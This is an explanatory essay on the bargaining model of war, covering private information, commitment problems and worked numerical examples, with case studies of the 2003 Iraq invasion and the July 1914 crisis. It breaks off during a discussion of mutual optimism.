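# How well the bargaining model of war explains human conflicts, and what that implies for conflict between AI systems

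## The bargaining model and what it predicts

The bargaining model of war is a political science theory of why states and armed groups fight. It treats war as a failed negotiation. Two sides want the same thing, and fighting over it would hurt both, but something stops them from reaching or keeping a deal that both would prefer to fighting. The modern version developed in the 1990s and draws on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, report that it has displaced older accounts in widely used textbooks, and that scholars now apply it to civil wars, insurgencies and terrorism as well as to wars between states. Some researchers also use it to think about conflict between AI systems. How far they can trust it for that purpose depends partly on how well it explains human wars.

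In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argued that to explain a war, we need to know what kept the two sides from settling beforehand. Suppose a war ends with one side holding a disputed province and thousands dead on both sides. If the loser had handed over the province at the start, the winner would have the same territory and nobody would have died. Both sides know beforehand that fighting will harm them, so both have a reason to look for a settlement that spares them the harm. The older explanation, that somebody wanted something and thought it worth fighting for, explains the dispute but not why the two sides failed to settle it.

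### The bargaining range

Suppose states A and B dispute a strip of territory worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes the whole strip, and A's chance of winning, p, is 0.6. War costs A 0.1 and B 0.15, in the same units as the territory's value.

War is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25 to B. A will therefore refuse any peaceful share below 0.5, and B will refuse any deal that gives A more than 0.75, because that would leave B less than 0.25. Any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.75 is better than war for both sides, and the set of these divisions is called the bargaining range. In general, the range runs from p minus A's cost to p plus B's cost. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so it exists whenever either side's cost is above zero.

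Military power shifts the bargaining range along the strip but doesn't eliminate it. Slantchev (2014) points out in *National Security Strategy* that even a side that is certain to lose keeps some leverage. If A were sure to win, war would still be worth only 0.9 to A, so B might keep up to a tenth of the territory by sparing A the trouble of conquest.

Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of what is at stake, so a state that cares intensely about the territory has a low cost even if it expects heavy casualties. A low cost in this sense is the same as high resolve, the willingness to bear a great deal to get one's way.

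### Private information

So far, each side has known everything about the other. Now suppose A is unsure of B's resolve. B's cost of war is either 0.05 or 0.35, and only B knows which. A makes one demand, which B can either accept or reject by going to war.

A resolute B, with the cost of 0.05, will let A have up to 0.65. An irresolute B, with the cost of 0.35, will let A have up to 0.95. A can demand 0.65 and be certain of peace, or demand 0.95 and risk war. If q is the chance that B's cost is high, demanding 0.95 is worth 0.95q + 0.5(1 − q) to A, since a resolute B will fight and war is worth 0.5 to A. This is more than 0.65 whenever q is above one third. At even odds, for instance, demanding 0.95 is worth 0.725 to A, even though it leads to war half the time.

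In that case, A took a calculated risk and lost, but it did not make a mistake. The war is still wasteful, because A and the resolute B would both have preferred any share for A between 0.5 and 0.65 to fighting. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) calls this the risk-return trade-off. A more generous offer makes peace more likely but leaves less for the side that makes it, and the best compromise usually carries some risk of war.

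The example also shows that more uncertainty does not always mean more war. When q is below one third, A plays safe and there is no war. Just above one third, the chance of war jumps to nearly two thirds, then falls as A grows surer that B is irresolute. A higher cost of war also makes A more cautious. If war cost A 0.3 instead of 0.1, A would gamble only when q exceeded about 0.54.

A cannot learn B's resolve by asking, because both kinds of B would give the same answer. An irresolute B that passed for a resolute one would keep 0.35 of the territory instead of 0.05, so A has no reason to believe what B says. Fearon proves a version of this for his own model. If B can announce anything without penalty, then in any equilibrium where A does not pick its demand at random, A makes the same demand and runs the same risk of war as if B had stayed silent. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies from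 which neither side gains by departing alone.) In this theory, private information therefore means something one side knows about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and that the first side may gain by misrepresenting.

A costly signal, meaning an action that a weaker or less resolved side would lose too much by copying, can sometimes overcome the problem by showing strength or resolve. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, stationing troops abroad, and making public threats that would embarrass a leader who backed down. None of these is a sure remedy, and the most convincing signals tend to create a real danger of war, so signalling can make war more likely. A side also has reason to send a costly signal only if it can expect to keep some of what is saved by avoiding war. In the example, the resolute B can't expect this, because A will take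 everything above B's war value whether or not B signals.

Strength can be hidden as well as resolve. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.76 while B puts A's chance at 0.48. The gap of 0.28 is larger than the combined costs in the first example, 0.25, so both sides are too optimistic about war for any division to satisfy them both. This is called mutual optimism. Slantchev derives the general rule that disagreement about the chance of winning rules out a deal only when it is larger than the combined costs of war. A modest disagreement therefore still leaves room for a deal when those costs are high.

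Fearon uses the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 as a historical example. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew much more than the Russians did about its own recently reformed army. It could not use this knowledge in negotiations, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about Japanese troops, and Japan would have lost part of its advantage by explaining how it meant to win.

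### Commitment problems

The second route to war does not require private information. Suppose the prize is worth 1 in each of two periods, and whoever wins a war in the first period holds it in both. War costs A 0.2. A's chance of winning is 0.7 in the first period but will fall to 0.2 in the second. This time B makes the offers.

If A fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2. If A doesn't fight, B can give it at most 1 in the first period, which is that period's whole prize. In the second period, A's threat to fight will be worth 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, so B will offer nothing. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to A, which is less than the 1.2 it expects from fighting now, so A attacks.

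Both sides would prefer some deals to war. A share of 0.7 in each period, for example, would give A 1.4 and save B its own costs of war. B would gladly promise this today, but tomorrow it would have every reason to break the promise, and no court or police force stands above states to enforce it. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side would later have reason to break it and nobody can enforce it. The cause here is a power shift, a change over time in how likely each side would be to win. The result is a preventive war, one that a side starts because it expects to be weaker later. Fearon adds that the declining state can have reason to start such a war even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown.

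A smaller shift need not cause war. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, its threat of war in the second period would still be worth 0.3. Peace could then bring A as much as 1.3 in total, and B could prevent war by giving A at least 0.9 in the first period. In this example, B can prevent war as long as A's chance does not fall below 0.4.

That line depends on B making the offers. If instead A made the offer in the second period, and war cost B 0.1, A could claim 0.3 of the second prize even with a 0.2 chance of winning, because B would rather give up that much than fight. Peace would again be worth up to 1.3 to A, which would remove the reason for war.

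Powell's more general condition avoids this dependence by asking only what each side could secure for itself by fighting. Call that amount M, let V be the value of everything still to be divided, and let δ be the weight the sides put on the next period compared with this one. If B is the rising side, bargaining must break down when

δM_B(next period) − M_B(now) > V − [M_A(now) + M_B(now)].

The left side is how much B's fighting power grows. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after A and B have each received as much as they could get by fighting now. With B's cost at 0.1 and equal weight on both periods, the growth in the original example is 0.2 and the surplus is 0.3, so some arrangement of offers can keep the peace. That remains true unless A's chance of winning falls below 0.1.

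Powell finds the same mechanism in two other situations that Fearon had described. One is the advantage of striking first. If, in the one-period example, A's chance of winning is 0.75 when it attacks first and 0.45 when B does, A needs a share of at least 0.65 to keep the peace, but B will concede no more than 0.60. Some deals would still be better than war for both sides, but under any of them at least one side would gain by attacking first. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves, and thought it more likely that they narrow the range of deals both sides would accept and make other problems harder to solve.

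The other situation is a dispute over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns were reluctant to give them up, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

Fearon allowed one further cause of war, an issue that the two sides cannot divide, such as which prince will take a throne. Powell answered that they could still draw lots, with the same odds that war would give them. He argued that they don't because the loser could reject the result, which makes indivisibility another commitment problem.

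### What the model assumes

The examples treat each state as a unitary actor, a single decision-maker with one set of goals. Fearon conceded that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate but cumbersome name for his subject. The basic version leaves out leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the burden. Powell sketches an extension in which a ruling faction fights because victory would help it stay in office, even though the country as a whole would do better to settle.

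A second assumption is that rational leaders with the same information would reach the same estimate of who would win, so any disagreement must come from something one of them knows and the other does not. Two general staffs might instead study identical facts and reach different conclusions because war is complicated. That may well explain a war, but Fearon classes it as bounded rationality (reasoning limited by what people can work out), which falls outside his theory. This is a demanding assumption, and Lake and Wan name the rationality of decision-makers as the major challenge to the theory.

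The model treats war as a lottery that harms both sides and gives everything to a winner picked by chance. Few wars are like that. Slantchev notes that most end while both sides could still fight, so later models let the sides bargain during the war as well as before it. Fearon also assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling with their states, and he names Hitler as a possible exception.

The simple model also treats peace as free, although armies cost money in peacetime. Powell shows that a state may rationally attack when deterring a rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate it. He quotes President Eisenhower, who wondered in 1953 whether the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war.

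### What would count as evidence

Leaders' own words are one source of evidence about why bargaining failed. If private information contributed, the documents should contain guesses about how much the other side would concede before fighting, warnings dismissed as bluffs, and decisions to accept some risk of war for better terms. If a commitment problem contributed, they should show that leaders could accept the terms on offer but expected the other side to break them once it was stronger.

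When an opponent refuses to back down, leaders should conclude that it is stronger than they had thought and lower their own estimate of winning. Fearon argued that this reasoning should appear in the archives if hidden military strength is often important. He knew of no clear instance in any international crisis, although leaders revise their views of an opponent's resolve all the time. This is one scholar's impression rather than the result of a systematic search, but it counts against the purely rational account of mutual optimism. Fearon accepted that bounded rationality might be the more important cause of disagreements about who would win.

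Another approach is to count wars and test whether they become more frequent when conditions such as the size of a power shift or the cost of fighting change. The model's predictions have to come from conditions that vary, because hidden information and the lack of a world government are always present and so can't explain why one dispute ends in war and another does not, as Fearon conceded. Single outbreaks may be unpredictable, as Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term*, but that doesn't rule out predicting how often wars occur. Measurement is difficult because researchers have to find public evidence of what governments were trying to hide.

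Laboratory experiments avoid this difficulty because the experimenter sets the odds and the costs, decides who knows what, and can change one of these while holding the rest fixed. They give the cleanest evidence of cause and effect, but the participants are playing for small stakes in a game somebody else designed.

It is fairly easy to show that some rational model fits a historical war. Powell points to a game theory result that almost any behaviour is consistent with some equilibrium once bargainers have private information, which makes it hard to rule such accounts out by logic alone. There are also many other models. Slantchev (2003), in *The Power to Hurt*, derives costly fighting between states that have no private information, under assumptions that favour peace. A war that fits one of these models may fit several, and they have different implications for what would have prevented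 it. Wolford (2024), in *The bargaining framework and Russia's invasion of Ukraine*, lists as one of the framework's advantages that it helps researchers identify possible mechanisms in historical cases and rule some out. Finding a model that fits does not rule out the others, so researchers also need evidence to do that.

Powell, who also thinks that private information accounts poorly for long wars, tries to do this for the Second World War in Europe. In the 1930s Britain and France were unsure what Hitler wanted, and they made one concession after another in the hope of satisfying him. The British government became more willing to fight as it grew surer of his aims, whereas a purely informational account would have Britain and France end up at war because they underestimated what he would settle for. Hitler was uncertain too. On 22 August 1939 he told his commanders that the West would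 probably stay out, and Powell admits that the evidence before the summer of 1940 is compatible with a war that began because Hitler misjudged Britain. His argument depends on the fact that by that summer Hitler knew Britain had refused to come to terms and still attacked.

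## Case study: the 2003 Iraq war

The ceasefire that ended the 1991 Gulf War barred Iraq from having weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical or biological). United Nations inspectors spent much of the decade looking for them and destroying what they found, while Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the work. The inspectors left in 1998. After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush's administration demanded proof that Iraq had disarmed. Saddam let inspectors back in in late 2002, but their results were ambiguous. On 17 March 2003 Bush gave Saddam 48 hours to leave the country, and on 20 March the United States and its allies invaded. They overthrew him within weeks, then searched the country and found no such weapons and no active programme to make them.

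Saddam lost his government and later his life. The United States spent most of a decade occupying a country that did not have the weapons the invasion was meant to remove. Both sides would apparently have been far better off if Iraq had shown convincingly that it was disarmed and the United States had not invaded. Scholars who use the bargaining model have to explain what prevented that deal, and they disagree about whether the model can explain it.

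### Lake's test of the model

David Lake, an early supporter of the bargaining model, tested it against the Iraq war in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010) and found it useful but inadequate. He credited it with drawing attention to the choices of both governments. He also agreed that there was a real commitment problem, because Iraq could not credibly promise never to develop weapons of mass destruction or share them with terrorists. But he thought the deeper dispute was probably over which country would dominate the Persian Gulf. On that view, the suspected weapons mattered because they made that rivalry hard to settle.

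He objects that the model cannot explain why the two sides failed to solve the commitment problem. He thinks they failed partly because the Bush administration already saw Saddam as uniquely evil, so it would have believed almost nothing he promised. Saddam also wanted Iran, and the Shiite majority at home that might rebel against him, to suspect that he still had the weapons. Anything he did to reassure Washington would also have reassured them. The standard model leaves out this difficulty because it has only two parties.

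Lake also doubts that private information was an important obstacle, because he thinks both governments deluded themselves. Washington disregarded evidence that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes and did not seek the best estimates of what a war would cost. Saddam never properly assessed how determined the Americans were. If Lake is right, better signals might not have helped much, because a costly signal only works on someone who is still weighing the evidence.

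The model also omits the cost of governing Iraq after the invasion and the domestic interest groups that Lake thinks contributed to the war. It could easily count the first as part of the cost of war. In the first territorial example, A expects war to cost 0.1 and refuses any share below 0.5. If it expected a cost of 0.4, it would accept as little as 0.2. A government that overlooks the cost of occupation will therefore demand too much. A bargaining range still exists, but any other obstacle to a deal becomes more dangerous.

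Lake concluded that scholars need a new behavioural theory of war that starts from how leaders actually form their beliefs. McKoy and Lake (2011) continued the debate in *Bargaining Theory and Rationalist Explanations for the Iraq War*, in the correspondence pages of *International Security*, where Lake's article had appeared.

### A model of secret arming

The most developed defence of the rationalist account came from the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro. Their *What Caused the Iraq War?* (2013) summarizes a model they set out in full in "Known Unknowns". They think Lake was too generous to the existing theory, which treats power shifts as things that simply happen, as when one country's economy outgrows another's. Washington, however, feared a shift that Iraq would have chosen to bring about.

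In their model, a target state decides whether to invest in new weapons. It pays for them now, but they change the balance of power only later. Until then, the target is still weak, and its rival can attack and end the programme. The rival has only imperfect intelligence when it decides whether to attack. It may discover the programme in time, but if it finds nothing, it can't be sure that there is no programme.

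A simplified version, which leaves out the full model's bargaining, shows how this can lead to war. Suppose the target loses 2 by arming and, if it succeeds, takes 10 from the rival. In a war, the target loses 10 and the rival loses 2, and the programme always ends. If the target arms, the rival has a one in four chance of finding out in time.

If the rival could see everything, there would be no war. It would attack a target that was arming, because losing 2 is better than losing 10. The target would then lose 12, so it would not arm, and the rival would see this and have no reason to attack. Debs and Monteiro find the same in their own model, where perfect information guarantees peace however large the potential power shift. In this example, even partial transparency is enough, because once the chance of discovery reaches 40 per cent, the target can no longer expect to gain from arming,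 even if the rival attacks only when it has proof.

When the rival has a one in four chance of detecting a programme, neither side can do best by being predictable. If the rival never attacked without proof, the target would always arm, and the rival would then do better to attack on suspicion. If the rival always attacked, the target would not spend money on arming, and the rival would be fighting wars against a target with no programme. In equilibrium, the target arms a quarter of the time. When the rival has found nothing, there is still a one in five chance of a hidden programme, so waiting carries an expected loss of 2, the same as war. The rival then attacks 60 per cent of the time, which makes the target indifferent between arming and not arming. Overall, there is a 45 per cent chance that the target has no programme and the rival attacks it anyway. Debs and Monteiro call such a war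 "mistaken" and put Iraq in this category.

If war costs the rival only 1, attacking is worthwhile once the chance of a hidden programme exceeds 10 per cent, instead of 20. The target arms less often, about 13 per cent of the time, but the rival still attacks 60 per cent of the time when it finds nothing, so the chance that it attacks an unarmed target rises to 52 per cent. If war cost more than 10, the rival would not attack even with proof of a programme. The threshold also depends on how effective war is. If a war costing 2 had only an even chance of ending the programme, the rival would need to think a programme 40 per cent likely before attacking.

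In the simplified version, halving the cost of war hardly changes the overall chance of war, because the target responds by arming less. Debs and Monteiro make the stronger prediction from their full model that war becomes more likely overall as its cost falls relative to the power shift it is meant to prevent, and as the rival gets worse at detecting arming.

They use these two conditions to explain why the United States attacked Iraq, and why it did so after 2001. The attacks of 11 September made American leaders less confident that their intelligence agencies would spot a threat in time, and more worried about what would happen if they missed one. The 1991 war suggested that beating Iraq again would be easy, while a nuclear-armed Saddam would be almost impossible to remove. North Korea did have a nuclear programme, but it could also inflict terrible damage on the United States and its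 allies with conventional weapons. This left the United States with few options even before North Korea had nuclear weapons, so getting them would change less than it would for Iraq.

Lake had objected that constant problems can't explain why the United States attacked Iraq but not North Korea. The comparison addresses this objection by showing that the problems vary in severity. The comparison is still weak evidence for the theory, because Debs and Monteiro developed their model with the Iraq war in mind and already knew which country the United States had attacked.

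They also describe the invasion as a textbook application of the "one per cent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, under which the government should treat an unlikely catastrophe as if it were certain. The doctrine fits their model less well than they suggest. In the example, attacking on a 1 per cent suspicion makes sense only if a successful programme would harm the rival at least 100 times as much as the war would. A government might have believed that about a nuclear attack by terrorists. But if it treats a 1 per cent chance as a certainty whatever the stakes, it isn't weighing the risks.

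### Uncertainty on both sides

Lake replied in the same online debate that he could not see any uncertainty, because everyone in the administration was absolutely convinced that Iraq was developing the weapons. They were wrong, but a model of decisions under uncertainty does not describe people who feel certain. He also thought that the model left Saddam's conduct unexplained. By the autumn of 2002 the United States clearly meant to attack, which gave Saddam a strong reason to show that he was disarmed, yet by Lake's account he kept obscuring the truth.

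Debs and Monteiro answered that American officials were unsure whether Iraq was arming and doubted that they would catch a future attempt in time. The two accounts therefore differ on what officials believed. They also predict different reactions to reassuring inspections. Officials who were unsure should have become less eager for war if inspectors found no sign of arming, unless they were mainly worried about a future attempt.

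William Spaniel, then a doctoral candidate at the University of Rochester, argued that the inspections did go well and that Washington ignored this. He accepted that the model may describe the period before February 2003, when Saddam had some reason to think the Americans were bluffing because they had answered earlier violations with nothing worse than occasional air strikes. Then 100,000 American troops arrived in Kuwait, which was a costly signal of resolve. Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, later wrote that the Iraqis became "almost frantic" in supplying documents and finding people for his team to interview. Spaniel argued that if imperfect information had been the obstacle, the United States should have gone back to negotiating at this point.

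Spaniel adds that inspections can keep the peace without revealing everything. They stop the target from building weapons in the cheapest places, so arming costs more and a smaller concession is enough to prevent it. In the example above, the target gains 10 by arming at a cost of 2, so a concession worth 8 would remove its reason to arm. The rival would rather fight, at a cost of 2, than concede that much. If inspections raised the cost of arming to 8.5, a concession worth 1.5 would be enough, and the rival would prefer that to war.

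In a comment below his post, Debs and Monteiro pointed out that Blix's reports to the UN at the time were much more ambiguous than his memoirs. They also argued that fear of a future programme might have been enough to cause the war even if Washington had known that Iraq had none in March 2003. This is consistent, but it makes what the inspectors could find less important. If a clean report could not have prevented the war, the main obstacle to peace was Iraq's inability to commit to not starting a programme later, which is close to what Lake had said.

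Debs and Monteiro combine the two explanations. In their model, a state that could see any new programme begin would not need its rival to promise not to arm, because the threat of attack would be enough to deter the rival. When the power shift comes from secret arming, a commitment problem causes war only if there is also an information problem.

Saddam's behaviour may have depended less on what Washington knew about Iraq than on what he thought it knew. If he assumed that American intelligence had discovered that the weapons were gone, the accusations would have looked like a pretext, and he would have seen little point in proving something his enemy already knew. He could also have kept Iran guessing without much fear of misleading the United States. American officials, who did not know the truth, would have taken his reluctance as a sign of guilt. Steve Coll's history *The Achilles Trap*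 (2024), which draws on captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, supports this account, reporting that Saddam took it for granted that the CIA knew he had no such weapons.

In the numerical example, both sides know that the chance of discovery is one in four. Saddam seems to have put it much higher than the Americans did. A more elaborate rationalist model could include uncertainty about what the other side knows, but it would still have to explain why he overrated the CIA so badly. His mistake is compatible with such a model if he had good reasons for it, but supports Lake's argument if he simply believed that his enemy knew everything.

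### The occupation

The political scientist Erik Voeten, writing in Washington Monthly, liked the Debs and Monteiro theory but did not see how it explained the occupation. Their argument depends on the war being cheap, but he says that occupying and democratizing Iraq was part of the plan from the start. Lake had similarly criticized the administration for judging the war's effectiveness by whether it would remove Saddam, without considering the anarchy that might follow. He called this failure irrational, although he suspected that it might have been deliberate, because a realistic estimate would have reduced public support for the war.

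The rejoinder by Debs and Monteiro does not really answer this. They say that no useful theory explains everything about a war, and that theirs identifies conditions that made this one more likely. But the expected cost of war is one of the two main quantities in their theory. If American leaders badly misjudged it for reasons the theory does not cover, the theory explains only how they acted on their estimate, not why they made it.

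Voeten also asked why the same reasoning would not justify attacking Iran, since bombing a few nuclear sites should cost less than occupying a country for years. Debs and Monteiro had argued that even a limited strike would be costly, because some of the sites were near cities or deep underground, and would probably not end the programme. They also thought that an Iranian bomb would change relatively little, because the American and Israeli nuclear deterrents were strong. The US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026 is an obvious new test of the theory. Testing it there would require evidence of what the two governments expected the war to cost and how well they thought they could monitor Iran's programme.

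### What historians have found

Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides two decades of research by historians and political scientists into two schools. The security school thinks Bush invaded mainly to protect the United States from Iraq's suspected weapons and its links to terrorists. The hegemony school thinks the weapons were largely a pretext for a war to preserve American dominance. Stieb notes that both schools work from the same small body of sources, because most of the government's records are still closed. The security school generally accepts officials' stated motives unless something contradicts them, while the hegemony school thinks officials had strong reasons to hide their motives.

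The security school gives Debs and Monteiro some support. Its leading historian, Melvyn Leffler, finds that the administration did not fixate on Iraq during its first nine months and that its view of acceptable risk changed dramatically after 11 September. But Leffler also emphasizes how angry, frightened and vulnerable officials felt, and describes their visits to Ground Zero and meetings with bereaved families. Debs and Monteiro take the administration's heightened sensitivity to risk as given, and concede that a rationalist theory cannot explain where preferences come from. Leffler helps explain where that sensitivity came from, and much of his explanation involves emotion.

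Butt (2019), in *Why did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?*, disputes the preventive-war account altogether. He complains that its evidence is mostly public statements by officials trying to sell the war, which show what they argued but not necessarily what they believed. He also cites intelligence that cast doubt on their case. In early 2002, American agencies did not rank Iraq among their five most pressing concerns. Later that year, thirty relatives of Iraqi scientists told the CIA that, as far as they knew, the nuclear programme had stopped in the 1990s. The Pentagon's own intelligence agency expressed doubts in a report about the chemical and biological weapons.

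This supports Lake's claim that much of the missing information was available, but it does not prove that an unbiased reader would have concluded that Iraq had disarmed. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the intelligence failure, thought no responsible analyst could have concluded that at the time. Butt says that French, German and Russian intelligence doubted that Iraq had rebuilt its nuclear programme, while Stieb reports the security school's view that few analysts anywhere realized how little Iraq was doing. Both can be true, because analysts can doubt that a programme exists without being sure that it doesn't.

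Butt's own explanation poses a more basic problem for the bargaining model. He argues that the attacks of 11 September damaged America's reputation as a power not to be challenged, and that only winning a war could restore it. In his view, Afghanistan was not enough, and Saddam could offer no substitute. If fighting brings a benefit that no deal can match, the bargaining range can disappear. In the first territorial example, the two sides' costs add up to 0.25, so if demonstrating its strength were worth more than that to A, there would be no deal that both sides preferred to war.

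Defenders of the model could answer that Butt is describing a costly signal aimed at other countries. That would keep his argument within rationalist theory, but Iraq and the United States would still have had nothing to negotiate. Two reviewers for H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for historians and political scientists, found Butt's article plausible but not fully convincing. Richard Hanania noted that Butt had no "smoking gun" evidence, and Jeremy Pressman thought he had overlooked domestic politics.

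Historians also disagree about whether Bush's threats and demands in the autumn and winter of 2002 were a real attempt to avoid war. Some think he had decided earlier that year to invade and used diplomacy to make the war look legitimate. If they are right, the inspections crisis was not a negotiation, and Saddam's late cooperation could not have changed the outcome. A bargaining explanation would then have to begin with the earlier decision. Historians have argued much less about the Iraqi side, although Stieb says there is outstanding work on it.

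### What the case can decide

The war shows that fear of a power shift can be enough to cause a preventive war, even when no shift is coming. Iraq was not about to become stronger, but US leaders feared that it might. Any account based only on the actual military balance, and not on leaders' beliefs about it, will fail to explain such wars.

It is still unclear whether the leaders' mistakes caused the war. Debs and Monteiro argue that misperceptions were not necessary for the war and so were not really causes, but something can be a cause without being necessary. If two people each start a fire that would have burned down a house alone, both have burned it down, even though neither fire was necessary. Lake can show that both governments deluded themselves, but not that clear-sighted leaders would have avoided the war. Scholars still disagree about whether Al Gore would have invaded if he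 had won the 2000 election.

Internal records could narrow the disagreement. If Bush's advisers privately estimated the odds that Iraq had a weapons programme and discussed what inspection results would satisfy them, that would favour the informational account. If they agreed that no result could make Saddam safe to leave in power, either a commitment problem or the prior conviction that Lake describes would be more plausible. If they talked mostly about what a victory would teach other countries, that would be strong evidence for Butt's account.

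Lake's later work makes the case harder to use as a test. He had presented Iraq as a reason to build a behavioural theory, but Lake and Wan list his 2010 article among efforts to explain seemingly irrational wars within a rational framework, through the incentives of the leaders who chose them. Debs and Monteiro also point out that rationalist models can include domestic audiences. These extensions may well be right. But once rationalist theory can include leaders' private incentives and everyone Saddam was trying to impress, the Iraq war can count against it only if researchers say in advance which incentives and audiences should matter.

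## Case study: the July 1914 crisis

Governments began publishing their papers on the July 1914 crisis soon after the First World War broke out, and historians have studied them for a century. Much of the argument about Iraq, by contrast, depends on records that are still closed. Yet scholars who use the bargaining model still disagree about which obstacle to a deal mattered most in 1914.

### From Sarajevo to general war

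On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Leaders in Vienna blamed Serbia and wanted to crush it. Because Russia might defend Serbia, they asked their ally Germany what it would do. On 5 July Kaiser Wilhelm II promised Germany's full support, even if that meant war with Russia, and his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, backed him the next day. Historians call this promise the "blank check".

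On 23 July Austria sent Serbia an ultimatum written to be rejected. The next day Russian ministers agreed in principle to mobilize part of their forces if Austria attacked. Austria declared war on Serbia on 28 July and shelled Belgrade on the 29th. Russia responded with a partial mobilization against Austria, then on 30 July ordered a general mobilization that threatened Germany as well. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France, Russia's ally, on 3 August. On 4 August German troops entered neutral Belgium on their way to France, and Britain declared war on Germany. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, had not given Berlin a strong warning until 29 July.

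An explanation of the war has to account for Germany's promise, for Russia's decision to mobilize despite German threats, and for Britain's delay.

### Warnings that looked like bluffs

Fearon uses the crisis to show why leaders can't simply tell each other what they would fight for. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia would have said the same thing if it had meant to back down. When the German ambassador in London reported on 26 July that Britain might join France and Russia, Bethmann worried that the British and French would encourage Russia because they thought Germany was bluffing.

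Bethmann also hid his intentions. If Germany looked like the aggressor, he might lose the support of the Social Democrats at home and turn British opinion against Germany. He therefore avoided asking London directly what it would do, and pretended to go along with Grey's proposal for a mediation conference. Fearon suggests that this is why Grey was so slow to see that Germany needed a stronger warning.

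The private information account predicts this kind of evidence, though it fits Britain less well than Russia. The British cabinet was divided over whether to fight, so for most of July Grey had no settled resolve to reveal, whereas the model assumes that a state knows its own resolve and hides it from others.

The political scientist Frank Zagare gives a fuller explanation based on the same misjudgement in *Explaining the 1914 War in Europe* (2009). He treats Austria and Germany as one player and Russia and France as another. The first side decides whether to challenge the status quo. The second can give way, respond in kind or escalate, and the first can then escalate. In his account, general war came because Austria and Germany both expected Russia to stand aside. He calls the war unintended but not accidental, and leaves Britain's entry out of the analysis.

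A limited war was still possible on 29 July. Jagow had told the French and British ambassadors two days earlier that Germany would not mobilize if Russia mobilized only against Austria. After Russia's partial mobilization, German leaders thought Russian intervention much more likely than the Austrians did, and they urged Vienna to accept mediation. Vienna refused. Russia's costly signal had changed German leaders' minds, but by then the decision was Austria's. To explain how the crisis ended, Zagare has to relax his assumption that Germany and Austria were a single player.

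### Fear of Russia's growth

In 1914 Germany had the strongest army in Europe, but Russia was modernizing a much larger one that might overtake it by 1917. A power shift of this kind can create the commitment problem behind preventive war. The political scientist Scott Wolford interprets the war this way in a textbook, which the economist Roger Myerson reviews in *Game Theory and the First World War* (2021). Myerson explains why the Serbian dispute would have suited Germany. Austria had failed to support Germany in an earlier crisis, so Germany needed a quarrel that Austria could not avoid.

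Many German statements from 1914 express this fear of Russia, but Myerson doubts that the conditions for a rational preventive war existed, because Germany's leaders should have seen that they might suffer a costly defeat. In Powell's condition, that risk lowers what Germany could expect to secure by fighting now. This leaves a larger surplus to bargain over, so a larger shift in power would be needed to rule out a deal.

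Berlin's pleas for mediation also count against the idea that Germany simply wanted a war with Russia while it could still win one. Bethmann hoped that a quick Austrian attack would keep the war local. This is compatible with a weaker preventive motive, in which German leaders preferred a diplomatic victory but feared war less in 1914 than they would have in 1917. On 5 July the Kaiser said that Russia "was in no way prepared for war" and would think twice before fighting. Russia's lack of preparation was a reason to fight it soon, but its likely hesitation was also a reason to expect that it would back down.

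### The advantage of striking first

Van Evera (1984) argues in *The Cult of the Offensive* that before 1914 armies across Europe adopted offensive doctrines and civilians came to believe that attackers had the advantage. He regards this as a principal cause of the war.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves, and he doubts that they did in July 1914. Europe's leaders had lived at peace with the same military technology for years, and striking first had political disadvantages that worried them to the end. He thinks the belief in a first-strike advantage mattered mainly because it meant that a few costly signals were enough to commit both sides to war. The belief was also mistaken. Myerson points out that machine guns and barbed wire favoured defenders, and that the American Civil War had already shown how strong entrenched troops could be.

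Wolford's textbook combines this mechanism with private information to explain why Russia ignored Germany's threats. Germany might be a "preemptive" type, which believes it must attack as soon as Russia mobilizes, or a "safe" type, which trusts its defences. Both types want to stop Russia from mobilizing, so both issue the same warning. Suppose Russia would lose 2 units by abandoning Serbia, 10 in a general war, and nothing by mobilizing against the safe type. Russia should then mobilize if it thinks the chance that Germany is preemptive is below one in five. Myerson reports that Russia's leaders did think a German attack was very unlikely.

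Herwig argues in *“Military Doomsday Machine”?* that small groups of men in each capital chose war deliberately, as a means to an end, and were not forced into it by their war plans. His account would still allow a bargaining explanation, because in the model leaders choose war when the available deals look worse than fighting.

### Can rational enemies both be optimistic?

All sides went to war in August expecting to win quickly. This looks like mutual optimism, but some theorists doubt that mutual optimism can explain a war between rational states, because each state should lose confidence when it sees that the enemy is willing to fight.

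*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) illustrates the problem with dice. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. They then decide separately whether to play. If both agree, the player with the higher number wins one unit from the other, and each pays a small fee. If either refuses, nothing happens.

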